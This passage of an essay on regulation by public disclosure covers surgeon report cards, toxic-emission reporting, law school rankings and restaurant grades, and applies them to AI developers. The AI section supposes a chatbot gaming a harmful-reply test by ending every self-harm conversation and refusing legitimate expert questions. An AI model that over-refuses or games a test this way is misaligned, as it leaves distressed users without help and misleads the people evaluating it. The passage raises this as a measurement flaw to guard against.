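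OSHA named the worst offenders rather than holding up a safer competitor as an example, and others in the same trade improved their safety, presumably to avoid being next. But in the facial analysis audits, the companies that nobody had named still had large errors. One possible reason is that a factory manager who read about a neighbour's fine knew the same inspectors could turn up at any time, whereas Amazon could not know whether a few academics would ever test its software.

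### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that a surgeon who took hard cases would not automatically look bad. Several early studies found that care in New York had improved dramatically.

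Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that some of the improvement came from choosing patients more carefully. A surgeon can see signs of frailty that the state's database doesn't record, and can lower a published death rate by turning frail patients away. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

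An invented example shows how a death rate can improve while more people die. Suppose a hospital sees 100 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% would die after surgery, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% would die with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Operates on everyone | Turns away the very sick |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 120 | 100 |
| Deaths after surgery | 4 | 2 |
| Published death rate | 3.3% | 2.0% |
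| Deaths among all 120 patients | 4 | 6 |

To get round this problem, Dranove and colleagues looked at all elderly Americans who went into hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. This included patients who did not have surgery, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who was in the study. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

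The report cards did some good, since patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them. Surgeons also performed more bypasses, but shifted them towards healthier patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, Dranove and colleagues also found that hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

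These are short-run results from two states, and other changes in those states could explain part of them. The study also includes anecdotal evidence that hospitals took steps to improve quality, which might have helped patients later. Still, researchers who looked only at surgery patients would have missed the harm altogether.

### Factories and law schools that supply their own figures

Restaurant inspectors and OSHA collected their own evidence, but the US Toxics Release Inventory relies on factories to report how much of various toxic chemicals they release each year. The government publishes the figures. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) mentions the disclosure of toxic emissions among policies that often work. But factories commonly estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a reported fall can come from cleaner production, lower output or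 a new way of estimating. To tell which, a researcher would need separate measurements, such as readings from air monitors near the plant.

Universities also supply much of the data for their own rankings. In *Rating the Rankings*, published in *Contexts*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe reactions to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings that range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. They write that most educators dislike the methods but cannot safely ignore the results. The magazine has no legal power over a law school, so a ranking can evidently put pressure on an institution without a regulator's backing.

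Ranked organisations have an incentive to improve whatever the ranking counts. For example, if a ranking uses only full-time students' test scores, a law school can raise its position by moving applicants with low scores into a part-time programme. It then looks more selective without having changed whom it teaches. Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, had a similar worry about grading health insurers, and told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that they might chase the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them.

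### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Disclosure seems to work best when the published measure is close to the harm. Some AI products can be measured this way. A count of the sexualised pictures that Grok posted is nearly a count of the harm itself, and researchers who posed as 13-year-olds could see directly whether a chatbot helped plan an attack. Catastrophic risks offer nothing comparable to count, so critics grade model cards and safety frameworks, which mostly describe a company's precautions rather than show how well they work.

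The surgeons' death rates measured something very close to the harm, but publishing them still backfired because they left out the patients whom surgeons turned away. Similarly, if a test counts only harmful replies, a chatbot can score perfectly by ending every conversation about self-harm, which leaves a distressed teenager with no help. The Youth AI Safety Institute guarded against this by also marking ChatGPT down when it failed to offer a crisis hotline. Tests of dangerous capabilities likewise need to measure how often a model refuses legitimate questions from doctors or biologists.

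It also matters whether outsiders can check the measure. For AI, they can check how public products behave, but little else. Anyone can question a chatbot thousands of times, which is easier than inspecting a kitchen. But only the developer can see most of its internal tests, its security and the models it has not released. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest to on-site inspectors, and even they have to accept redactions. In this respect, most AI developers are more like factories that estimate their own emissions than workplaces that OSHA inspects.

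AI models are harder to check than restaurants because they can change faster. A kitchen that earns an A in March will probably be much the same in April, but an AI developer can replace its model a week after a test. Testers would need to repeat their tests with each major release, which is practical for automated prompts but expensive for expert studies of biological weapons.

The people who see a rating must also be able to act on it. Diners could walk to the restaurant next door, and workers with a union could bargain. How they receive the information matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding an alert for the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants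 that got one alert became less likely to get another.

Business customers and sought-after researchers have this kind of power over AI developers. Ordinary users can change chatbots easily, but few are likely to read a safety index first. An alert inside an app store would probably reach more of them than a report on a nonprofit's website. But the people at risk are often not customers, so somebody else has to act on their behalf. A woman whom Grok undressed in a photograph could not protect herself by cancelling a subscription, and the possible victims of an engineered disease have no relationship with the developer.

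Publicity carries more weight when a regulator backs it. OSHA had already fined the employers it named, and Los Angeles could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. State attorneys general can take enforcement action against AI developers, but California has no inspectors to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks. A press release about a missing model card therefore carries less weight than one about an unguarded machine, which follows an inspection.

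Because there are so few AI developers, news of a rival's embarrassment reaches all of them within hours, even without a trade magazine. But Johnson's result depended on thousands of not-yet-named employers who wanted to avoid being named. A scorecard that grades every large AI developer in every edition leaves few companies in that position, so it has to work mainly by pressuring companies to improve bad grades.

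Johnson's study also could not be repeated with only a dozen companies. An auditor could instead randomise which weaknesses to publish. Suppose the auditor finds 100 comparable weaknesses in several companies' chatbots, reports all of them privately, and publishes a random 50, naming rivals that do not have them. If the companies repair 40 of the published weaknesses and 25 of the others within three months, publicity probably made a difference. Some weaknesses would be too dangerous to publish, and a company might fix a whole group of them at once, which would make the comparison less clear. The results would still be better evidence of publicity's effect than a policy change that happens to follow a critical letter.
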